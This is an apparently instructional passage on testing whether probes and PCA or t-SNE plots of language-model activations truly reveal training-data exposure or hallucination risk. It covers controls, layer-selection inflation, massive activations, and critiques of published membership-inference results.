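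Even a clean split shows only that the probe works on more items from the same source. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to recognise correct answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA items but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes of language learners' proficiency, and attributes it to the probes' reliance on the language and topic of the essays. A second test set from a different source is therefore worth including.

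### Scoring the probe

Researchers mostly use three scores. AUC, as before, depends only on how the probe ranks the items. Balanced accuracy requires a threshold, above which the probe labels an item as seen:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of seen items labelled seen + share of unseen items labelled unseen)

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is the share of seen items the probe correctly flags when it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of unseen ones.

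In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed that an attack's average accuracy can be misleading. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and tested a simple attack that guesses an image was in the training half if the classifier's error on it is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But its most confident guesses, for the 1% of images with the lowest error, were right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught no training images. It was reliable only at identifying unseen images, since every image in the 1% with the highest error was unseen.

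AUC can hide the same problem. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is about 0.51, even though it fully exposes a few people. AUC also doesn't show where to set the threshold or how rare the target is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions will lead to hallucinations, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones.

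Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the threshold. If every score rises on a new dataset, the probe may label everything as seen and get 50%, even if it still ranks the items perfectly. Braun avoids this by putting the threshold at the median score, which works when the seen and unseen sets are similar in size.

Measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate requires a lot of data. With 100 unseen test items, a 1% false positive rate corresponds to one item, and 100 items are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. A small shift affecting every item may also produce hardly any confident detections, so a low true positive rate doesn't show that the seen and unseen sets are the same. AUC is therefore better for testing whether there is any separation, while the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is better for accusing a developer of training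 on a particular book.

### How a probe can succeed by luck

Suppose a model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A researcher has 3,000 training items and 200 test items, half of them seen. If the training items are in general position, meaning roughly that none of their vectors is a weighted combination of the others, a linear probe can fit them perfectly whatever their labels. To see why, write the desired result for each item as an equation:

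w·x̃ᵢ = ỹᵢ, for i = 1, …, 3,000

With 3,000 independent equations and 4,096 unknown weights, there is always a solution. The probe could reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels were random, so training accuracy is not evidence that the model separates seen from unseen inputs. Adding items fixes this only slowly. With 8,192 items, twice the number of coordinates, a linear probe could still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings. A penalty on the weights usually prevents a perfect fit, but training accuracy still overestimates accuracy on new items.

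The test items provide a fair score, but a noisy one. If the probe is only guessing, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. For a layer that the researcher chose in advance, 57% would be two standard errors above chance, which is some evidence of a real effect. But if the researcher tries all 32 layers and reports the best, and the layers' scores are independent, the best will average about 57% by luck alone. In one such experiment out of twenty, it will be above 60%. With 2,000 test items, the lucky best would average only about 52%.

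Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the residual stream it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore tend to score alike, so 32 layers give fewer than 32 independent chances of a high score by luck. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three highest-scoring layers of each model were nearly tied. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the score by between 0.001 and 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), and by at most 0.010 in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

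The inflation from choosing a layer on the test data can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of neural networks trained on brain recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the output layer only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data. Even an inflation of 0.02 matters when testing for exposure, because many attacks on well-matched sets score only a few points above chance. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the AUC of the layer that scored highest on their held-out texts, and they had only about 100 of these texts for WikiMIA, so their figures are probably somewhat inflated.

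The solution is to choose the layer using only the training data. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives a clear example. He read one vector at the end of each of 444 programming tasks and tried to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. The procedure was:

1. Put a random 80% of the tasks in the training portion and 20% in the test portion.
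2. Divide the training portion into five folds. For each combination of layer and penalty, fit a probe on four folds, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has had a turn.
3. Refit the combination with the best average on the whole training portion.
4. Score it once on the test portion.
5. Repeat everything with 50 different random splits.

The average test AUC was 0.881. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of the splits, layer 29 in 13, and one of six other layers in the rest. This variation mattered little, because the cross-validated AUCs of all eight layers were between 0.873 and 0.878.

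### Controls

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure. If the probe still consistently beats chance, information is leaking from the test items into the training, perhaps through the standardisation or the way the researcher made the folds. Lee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.500 with random labels, which is the chance level expected without leakage.

Shuffling doesn't show how much a probe could gain by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The only way to succeed was to recognise the word and remember its label. They then defined

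selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

A similar control for seen and unseen inputs would give each entity a random label, keep that label for every question about the entity, and deliberately let entities appear in both the training and test portions. The score would measure how well a probe can do by recognising names. However, Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that how to extend them to whole sentences is less clear.

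*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward memorisation and don't resemble real language, because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb in them. It proposed an alternative criterion, but according to Belinkov, later work found it almost equivalent to selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure accounts for how complicated the probe has to be, and it varied less than accuracy across ten probe settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still recommends selectivity for interpreting high probe scores.

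Another control is to fit the same probe to a different model. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones, the linear probe still scored 96.3%. A random network is too weak a baseline for testing exposure, because a trained model represents topics and dates better even if it never saw the texts. The right comparison is the same model just before it trained on the seen set. In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers only need to keep a copy of the original model.

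Researchers can also fit a probe to the embedding layer, which contains the original token vectors before any attention. The average of these vectors is similar to a word count, so if a probe on it separates the sets as well as probes on later layers do, the model's computation has added nothing to the separation. But higher accuracy at later layers doesn't prove exposure. Braun ran probes on pairs of groups made up entirely of unseen texts, and in one case the accuracy still varied by 29.1 points from layer to layer.

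A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can try to remove it. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone predicted with an AUC of 0.657 whether the code would pass. He used the training tasks to estimate how each coordinate changes with length, then subtracted the estimated effect from every vector. The probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of the signal was not a linear effect of length.

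Comparing the fitted probe with random directions shows whether the fitted direction separates seen from unseen texts unusually well. Lee and colleagues found that a probe using only 100 randomly chosen coordinates still had an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.952 for all of them, so their signal was spread widely through the activations. If random directions separate the texts almost as well as the fitted probe does, the two sets differ in some broad way, and topic or style is a likely explanation.

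Finally, a permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a score as high as the real one. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, each time choosing the layer and fitting the probe again, and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B)

Because every shuffle repeats the search over layers, the test accounts for the possibility that the best of 32 tries scores well by chance. If several items share an entity, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole entities. Refitting the probe on each shuffle matters because the fit itself can pick up chance patterns. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, a test that kept the fitted probe and only resampled the items gave false alarms up to 8.7% of the time. With refitting, the rate was at most 2.5%. Ridge regression makes refitting fast because its predictions are a fixed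 matrix multiplied by the labels, so each shuffle takes only one multiplication.

A small p-value rules out chance and nothing else. Sets that differ in date or topic would pass this test easily.

### What high and low scores mean

A high score on held-out items, with clean controls, shows that a probe can decode the label from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov describes experiments in which it apparently doesn't. In one, researchers trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. In another, researchers removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing an easily decoded property sometimes did little damage to the model's predictions.

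Other properties do affect the output. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which researchers used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences designed to test this. Probe accuracy alone can't show whether a property affects the output. Testing that requires an intervention, such as steering, in which researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction.

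A low score is also hard to interpret, because it shows only that this kind of probe, at this token and layer and with this many items, failed to detect the information. Braun, summarising Belinkov's survey, calls a negative result "weak evidence of absence". Di Cicco wanted to test whether activations also change in a recognisable way when a model successfully repairs its own code, but only 14 of 266 first repairs worked. That was far too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions, so he drew no conclusion.

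The same caution applies when probing for exposure. Meeus and colleagues' linear probe did no better than chance at detecting sequences planted in CroissantLLM's training data, although another attack could detect them.

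## Drawing and reading a PCA plot

Many papers show a scatter plot of activations with a probe's score or instead of one. Each dot is one input. Two separate clouds of dots can look more convincing than any AUC, but a PCA plot can show them even when the model trained on neither group. It can also show a single cloud when a probe would separate the groups almost perfectly.

### The computation

Suppose a researcher has saved one activation vector for each of n inputs, all from the same layer and token position, and each vector contains d numbers. The steps are:

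1. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns.
2. Subtract the average vector x̄ from every row to get a centred matrix X_c. Use one average for all the inputs, because subtracting each group's own average would erase any gap between the groups.
3. Decide whether to rescale the columns.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition X_c = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1, called principal components. S contains one number for each direction, in decreasing order: s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …
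5. Place the dot for input i at the coordinates (xᵢ − x̄)·v₁ and (xᵢ − x̄)·v₂.
6. Report the share of the variance that the plot captures, (s₁² + s₂²) / Σ sₖ², and colour the dots by label.

The first component is the unit vector v that maximises the variance of the projected dots:

(1/(n − 1)) Σ [v·(xᵢ − x̄)]²

The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first. PCA doesn't use the labels to find either component. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter which group is on the left.

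A PCA plot that captures a very low share of the variance may show mostly noise. If 200 inputs had 4,096 coordinates of pure noise, the top two components would still capture about 1.5% of the variance, so a plot of 200 inputs that captures only 2% may show little besides noise. Even a plot that captures a high share may not be informative about the labels, because that variance may be unrelated to them.

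### Very large activations and the choice of scale

If the coordinates aren't rescaled, those with large values can determine the PCA axes. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations appeared only in the same two coordinates, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition of a massive activation as one with a magnitude over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

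*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations are still common in language models, and traces them to a single coordinate in the input to one of the model's MLPs. When that coordinate passes a threshold, the MLP's output contains massive activations.

Sun and colleagues found that these values stay nearly constant whatever the input. Subtracting the average therefore removes them if every saved vector contains them, but not if only some do. This can happen if a researcher saves the vector at the final full stop of each input, which is also the first full stop in a one-sentence input but usually isn't in a longer one. If one coordinate is 1,000 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest, its variance is 500² = 250,000. Even if the other 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 1 each, this one accounts for 98.4% of the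 total. The plot will show two tight clusters, one of single-sentence inputs and one of longer inputs. If the seen texts are shorter, the colours will match the clusters.

Averaging over all tokens causes a similar problem. A value of 1,000 at the starting token adds 20 to the average of a 50-token text and 10 to the average of a 100-token text, so the averaged coordinate reflects the text's length. Leaving the starting token out of the average helps, as does checking whether one or two coordinates make up most of v₁.

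Another remedy is to standardise the columns, which gives every coordinate a variance of 1. A component then has high variance only if many coordinates vary together. But standardising makes the plot depend on the model's coordinate system, which can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. PCA on unscaled activations avoids this problem but depends on how widely the activations spread in each direction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) notes that this is also somewhat arbitrary, since stretching one direction and adjusting the later layers to compensate would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neither choice is clearly right, so it helps to draw both plots and to be suspicious of a gap that appears in only one.

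### How a plot can hide a separation

Consider two groups of equal size, one seen and one unseen. Along some direction, their averages are a distance δ apart, and each group has a standard deviation of σ. The two averages are δ/2 on either side of the overall average, so the total variance along that direction is

σ² + δ²/4

Suppose exposure moves the groups 4 units apart and the standard deviation within each group is 1. The total variance along the exposure direction is then 1 + 4 = 5. The midpoint between the groups is two standard deviations from each group's average, so if the values in each group follow a bell curve, a threshold there classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly.

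Now suppose the activations also vary in two perpendicular directions unrelated to exposure, perhaps topic and sentence length, with variances of 25 and 16. PCA ranks directions by variance, so these two become the axes of the plot. The groups have the same distribution along both, so the plot shows a single cloud with the colours mixed. If these three directions were the only ones, the plot would capture 41/46, or 89%, of the variance but leave out the one direction that separates the groups.

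Unequal group sizes make this worse. If a share p of the inputs is unseen, the gap δ between the group means adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. The same gap of δ = 4 adds 4 when half the inputs are unseen, but only 1.44 when 10% are.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows this kind of hidden separation in a small neural network. The network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to give two answers. The easy one was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. After training, the network got both right every time on new examples. But in a plot of the first two principal components of its last hidden layer, the dots formed two clusters defined entirely by the easy answer. The hard answer had almost no effect on the plot and appeared only in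 later components.

Both answers mattered equally to the network's task, so the variance of a feature was a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen and colleagues found that simpler features and features learned earlier generally took up more variance. In a language model, a trace of having seen a text once could easily take up less variance than topic, language or style.

### How a plot can show the wrong separation

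Now suppose the model trained on neither group, but the texts differ in style because one group is older. Along a style direction, the group means are 12 units apart, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. The total variance is 9 + 36 = 45, which is more than the 25 and 16 of the unrelated directions, so style becomes the first component. The plot shows two clean clusters that match the "seen" and "unseen" labels almost perfectly, even though the separation comes entirely from style and not from exposure.

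The table compares the directions in the two examples.

| Direction | Gap between groups | Standard deviation within groups | Total variance | Best accuracy from a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 12 | 3 | 45 | 97.7% |
| Unrelated, wider | 0 | 5 | 25 | 50% |
| Unrelated, narrower | 0 | 4 | 16 | 50% |
| Exposure | 4 | 1 | 5 | 97.7% |

Style and exposure separate the groups equally well, with a gap of four standard deviations in both cases. The plot shows style but hides exposure only because values along the style direction are three times larger.

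If the groups differ in both style and exposure, PCA won't give each its own axis. The two vary together across the groups, so the first component combines them. With the numbers in the table, that component would be about 93% style and 7% exposure, measured by squared weights. The plot wouldn't show how much of the gap came from each.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed how easily an irrelevant feature can dominate a PCA plot. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and saved activations from a middle layer. With ordinary prompts, PCA grouped the reviews by whether they were positive or negative. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The reviews now grouped mainly by the added word, and less strongly by whether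 they were positive or negative. A classifier that split the data along the first component was no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

They got a similar result with a more natural addition, a sentence stating whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The dots grouped mainly by Alice's opinion. In practice, dates, web formatting and the ending of a snippet can have the same effect as adding "Banana" to seen texts. Das and colleagues use a PCA plot of WikiMIA, in which the seen and unseen snippets form distinguishable clusters, to illustrate the difference between the two sets of texts.

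### Plots whose axes use the labels

A scatter plot of activations may look like a PCA plot but have axes chosen using the labels. The simplest is the difference-of-means axis. It shows separation that PCA can hide when the variance in that direction is small, but it will also show a gap where none exists.

Suppose 100 seen and 100 unseen inputs each have 4,096 activations that are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. By chance, the two groups' averages differ slightly in every coordinate. Over all the coordinates, the distance between them is about

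√(4,096 × 2/100) ≈ 9

When the researcher projects the same inputs onto this axis, the groups look perfectly separated, nine standard deviations apart, but new inputs would show no gap. A plot with this kind of axis is informative only if it shows inputs that the researcher didn't use to calculate the axis. Plots of group averages also rely on labels. One example is the plot by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, discussed with the experiments where exposure is known.

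Ji and colleagues used labels in another way, to choose which coordinates of the last layer to plot. They ranked the coordinates by mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing a coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the label, and plotted the top eight for dialogue, question answering and translation. The two colours represent queries that led to hallucinations and queries the model answered faithfully, so the figure is about hallucination risk, not seen and unseen news stories. It shows that some individual coordinates are related to that risk, but not that the groups separate along the main directions of variation, which a PCA plot would test. With thousands of coordinates to choose from, the best eight will look somewhat informative by luck unless the researcher selects them on one set of queries and plots another.

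### Why t-SNE is less reliable

Another popular method, t-SNE, doesn't use the labels, but its plots are harder to interpret than PCA plots. It first gives each pair of inputs a similarity based on their distance:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every input k other than i. The width σᵢ varies so that each input has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. The program then moves dots around a flat page until the similarities between them match those between the inputs as closely as possible.

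Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot can be almost meaningless. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the similarity fraction by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the similarities and the plot stay the same. Suppose that squared distances are 1 within groups and 10 between them. The actual distances are then 1 and about 3.2, and the groups are clearly separate. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the actual distances about 31.6 and 31.8, so the groups are barely distinguishable, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same clusters.

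This is a practical concern for activations, because unrelated variation in thousands of coordinates adds a roughly similar amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues note that in many high-dimensional datasets, all points are nearly the same distance apart. They produced strikingly different plots from 200 such points by changing the distances very slightly. In another test, t-SNE correctly showed two clusters, but adding a single point at the centre of the data made them disappear.

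Researchers have proved that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and far apart in the original data, so it is a reasonable way to look for groups worth investigating. But the size of a gap in the plot can't establish how far apart the groups are. Standard t-SNE also has no formula for placing new inputs on an existing plot. With PCA, anyone can project held-out inputs onto the same axes to see whether the pattern persists.

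### Published plots and the evidence behind them

The plots in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) are among the more convincing examples. To study whether models represent true statements differently from false ones, Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." The topic and sentence structure barely varied within each dataset, so little besides truth could dominate the first components. They saved activations at the punctuation mark ending each statement and subtracted the dataset's average. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, true and false statements separated along the top two components.

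Small changes could break the pattern. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead of the punctuation mark, the top components sometimes reflected the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" clustered whether they were true or false. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers clustered by features such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones for both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in opposite directions, so a truth probe trained on one kind of statement would have mislabelled the other.

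Marks and Tegmark didn't rely on the plots alone. They added three kinds of evidence:

- They tested whether probes worked on unrelated statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.
- They checked whether the probes were detecting probable text instead of truth. For this they trained probes on nonfactual text with either a likely or an unlikely last word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tended to be less probable, such as statements containing "not".
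- They changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's answers. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. Shifting activations in the 13-billion-parameter model along a difference-of-means axis from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85. The reverse change, from true to false, scored 0.97.

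An axis from the likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with truth, complicates the last result because it still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability were strongly correlated in the statements they used here. They also acknowledge that they can't use such simple statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Even so, the three tests rule out many more explanations than the plots do, and a plot of seen and unseen inputs needs similar tests to support it.

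The LAION-MI captions illustrate the opposite mistake, in which a plot seems to show that two sets match. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) describes building the set to test Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and converting the captions into embeddings with a separate model called CLIP. At first, seen and unseen captions looked different on a PCA plot, and a simple classifier separated them with 90% accuracy. After three rounds of filtering, the PCA distributions matched closely and the classifier was almost at chance.

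Das and colleagues nevertheless used only the text to outperform the best attack on the image generator. The clues they used were too rare to affect the plot. The strongest was a character that occurred in 0.60% of seen captions and in no unseen ones. A feature present in 0.3% of all the captions has a variance of only about 0.003 when coded as 0 or 1, and a CLIP embedding may not represent it at all. The original paper's measure of distance between sets of captions also showed a remaining mismatch. After filtering, the distance was 13.5 between seen and unseen captions, compared with about 9.8 between two random halves of the same set. Matching clouds on a PCA plot therefore can't replace the text-only baseline.

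Two 2026 papers plot activations for correct and hallucinated answers. In *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026), how well the two groups separate depends heavily on the task. The paper also reports AUCs for a score based on an input's distance from the average factual and average hallucinated activations. For the smallest Llama model tested, the AUC was 1.000 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and 0.983 on short questions from the HaluEval benchmark, but only 0.681 on HaluEval's summaries.

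The near-perfect scores need a text-only baseline. The published prompt templates for MuSiQue and HaluEval questions include an answer, and the labels come from the datasets, so the correct and hallucinated inputs may differ in length or wording. The best layers were layer 1 for MuSiQue and layer 3 for HaluEval, which is suspicious because the model has done little processing by then. The differences between tasks also changed with the model. The smallest Llama had an AUC of 0.741 on TruthfulQA, well below its score on HaluEval questions, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.944 on TruthfulQA and only 0.571 on HaluEval questions.

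*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* reports only "partial clustering" of supported and hallucinated answers in its PCA and t-SNE plots of averaged activations from LLaMA-2-7B. A small neural network trained on averaged activations had an AUC of 0.744 on 5,000 held-out answers, and a more complex probe that read every layer and token reached 0.858. These figures are much more informative than "partial clustering", but only because the answers were held out; the small network's AUC was 0.953 on data that included its training examples. Some overlap in the plots is expected, because false answers built on real associations can have activations similar to those of correct answers.

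### Checks before trusting a plot

Most of these checks need only the saved activations and a few extra lines of code.

- **Find out how the researchers chose the axes.** If they used the labels, the dots should be held-out inputs. For PCA, look for the share of variance and whether they standardised the activations.
- **Colour the same dots by date, length and topic.** If any of these matches the clusters as well as "seen" and "unseen" do, it is a plausible explanation for them. Add the last token and the number of sentences if massive activations could be involved.
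- **Shuffle the labels.** In a PCA plot, this changes the colours without moving any dots. Measure the distance between the two groups' averages on the plot and compare it with the distances from 1,000 shuffles. If the axes depend on the labels, recalculate them each time.
- **Fit PCA on one half of the inputs and project the other half.** If a few unusual inputs determined the axes, the pattern will probably weaken or disappear.
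- **Inspect later components.** Calculate an AUC for each of the first 50, for example, then test the best one on other inputs. With 100 seen and 100 unseen inputs, the best of 50 useless components would separate them with an AUC of about 0.60 by luck.
- **Report a held-out probe score beside the plot.** A single cloud with an AUC of 0.95 means that the plot has missed a separation. Two clusters with an AUC near 0.5 probably reflect something that varies within both groups, such as topic.
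- **Draw the same plot for a model that trained on neither set.** If the same coloured clusters appear, exposure isn't needed to explain them.

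## Results on texts split by date

Most of the published evidence that activations separate seen from unseen texts comes from texts split by date, so the separation could reflect either exposure or differences in date and topic. Most of the researchers who ran these experiments favour exposure as the explanation. Their best-known results, from 2024, come from models such as Llama 2 and Pythia, which are now several generations old.

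### Classifiers trained on the date labels

Ji and colleagues tested the idea on BBC headlines. They assumed that Llama-2-7B had trained on headlines from 2020, and took unseen ones from 2024, after the model's release. The two sets had similar lengths and sentence embeddings. They put each headline at the end of the query "Tell more details about the news:" and saved the activation x at the last token. Their classifier was a neural network instead of a linear probe:

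H = down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x)))

The up and gate steps each turn the 4,096 numbers in x into 11,008. SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero, so multiplying by its output keeps some of the 11,008 numbers and suppresses others. The down step combines the result into a prediction. These predictions had an accuracy of 80.24% and an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 80.28%. Ji and colleagues concluded that a model's internal states indicate whether it has seen a query in training.

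The paper gives no text-only baseline for this experiment, so it's unclear how close a classifier using only word counts would come to 80%. It also doesn't give the number of headlines, describing the set only as compact, and the classifier has about 90 million weights, so it could easily memorise a small set. Matched sentence embeddings don't rule out differences in wording, and news constantly introduces new names. An easy check would be to repeat the experiment on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and so didn't train on either set. If the accuracy were still about 80%, there would be no reason to attribute it to a model having seen the headlines in training.

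Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues' method, LUMIA, also trains on the date labels. They fitted a probe at every layer of Pythia and GPT-Neo models, using 80% of the texts in each set, and reported the best layer's AUC on the remaining 20%. The table compares their probes with Das and colleagues' text-only methods.

| Evaluation set | Text-only AUC | LUMIA probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
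| Gutenberg | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Temporal Wiki | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| arXiv, all against one month | 0.684 | 0.93 |

On WikiMIA and Gutenberg, the text alone was nearly enough to separate seen from unseen texts, so the probes could add little. Their advantage over the text alone is much larger on the other two datasets. Exposure during training could explain this, but so could differences between the texts that word counts miss. Fitting the same probe to a model trained on neither group of texts would help settle the question, but the LUMIA paper doesn't include that control.

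### A probe trained without date labels

LUMIA's 0.99 on WikiMIA looks like a large advance on the 0.698 that Liu and colleagues had reported, but the lower figure is better evidence of exposure. Liu and colleagues never trained their probe to separate old texts from new ones. Their procedure was:

1. Collect 100 to 200 texts that the model can't have seen, either because they appeared after its release or because ChatGPT wrote them in the style of the benchmark.
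2. Choose a random half and fine-tune a copy of the model on it for two passes. They call this copy the proxy model.
3. Run both halves through the proxy and train a logistic regression probe to separate their last-token activations.
4. Apply the probe to the original model's activations on the benchmark texts.

The proxy's training texts were chosen at random, so the two halves don't differ systematically in date or topic, and learning either wouldn't help the probe tell them apart. The table shows the probe's AUC on WikiMIA and on ArxivMIA, Liu and colleagues' set of abstracts. The seen abstracts come from a public reproduction of LLaMA's training data, and the unseen ones are from 2024 onwards.

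| Evaluation set | Model | Best other attack | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pythia-2.8B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| WikiMIA | OPT-6.7B | 0.658 | 0.681 |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 0.548 | 0.592 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.559 | 0.603 |

These results are modest. Even in its best setting, the probe caught only 19.6% of seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of unseen ones. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues object that the proxy may work differently from the original model, so a probe fitted to one may not suit the other. That's fair, but a mismatch would probably lower the score.

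A more serious problem is that fine-tuning on a text makes that text easier for the model to predict, so the probe may have learned to recognise predictable text in general. That alone could explain the probe's score of 0.698 on WikiMIA, because Maini and colleagues got about 0.7 with older articles that the Pythia developers had held back from training. Running Liu and colleagues' probe on the same held-back articles would show whether it also classifies them as seen.

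The ArxivMIA results count against this explanation. An attack that labels predictable texts as seen had an AUC of 0.451 with TinyLLaMA, so the unseen abstracts were slightly easier to predict. The probe's AUC was 0.592, so it must have picked up something other than predictability. But the two sets must also differ in some way unrelated to exposure, since training on an abstract shouldn't make it harder to predict.

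Date labels also entered the procedure indirectly. Liu and colleagues used a labelled fifth of each benchmark to choose the layer and the learning rate, and they chose the wording of the prompt by comparing results on ArxivMIA. With TinyLLaMA, the best of eight prompts raised the AUC from 0.543 on the bare abstract to 0.592, a gain larger than the probe's lead over the best other attack. They report the same 0.592 in their main results, so they probably chose the prompt using some of the texts behind that score. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025), which compares methods on ArxivMIA, reports an AUC of only 0.532 for the probe with TinyLLaMA.

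### What happens when the dates match

Liu and colleagues also tried their probe on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another team had deliberately contaminated with benchmark questions. Its training data contained the biomedical questions from PubMedQA once and those from CommonsenseQA twice. The unseen examples came from the same two datasets, so there was no deliberate gap in date or subject. The probe's AUC was 0.540 on PubMedQA and 0.519 on CommonsenseQA. With about 800 seen and 800 unseen test examples, the standard error is roughly 0.014, so the first result is nearly three standard errors above chance, while the second could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues call the performance unsatisfactory and attribute it to how rarely the questions appeared in training. Most pre-training text is similarly rare, so the result is relevant to ordinary use.

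LUMIA's results on the Pile are similar. The seen and unseen texts came from the same collection, but Duan and colleagues had made several versions of the unseen set, each with a different limit on overlap with the training data. The light filter in the table allows up to 80% of an unseen text's 13-word sequences to appear in the training data, and the strict filter allows up to 20% of its seven-word sequences. All figures are for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

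| Type of text | AUC, light filter | AUC, strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.570 | 0.690 |
| Web pages | 0.600 | 0.660 |
| Hacker News | 0.584 | 0.690 |
| arXiv papers | 0.577 | 0.800 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.600 | 0.950 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.580 | 0.980 |
| GitHub code | 0.770 | 0.930 |

The model is the same in both columns, so the increases come from the choice of texts. Some of the increase could be genuine, because removing unseen texts that are partly copied from the training data sharpens the contrast in exposure. But the strict filter also leaves the kind of unusual texts that Meeus and colleagues could separate from seen ones without the model.

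The light-filter column is the better test of exposure, and most of its figures are close to chance. Choosing the best of 36 layers on the test texts inflates them somewhat. If the layers were independent and all performed at chance, the best AUC would be about 0.56 on a single split of this size. The inflation is smaller here because the layers are correlated and the figures are averaged over three splits, so there may still be a small real signal. GitHub code is the exception at 0.770. Code contains distinctive variable names that a model could memorise, but these names could also distinguish one set of files from another without memorisation. This result needs a text-only baseline on exactly the same files.

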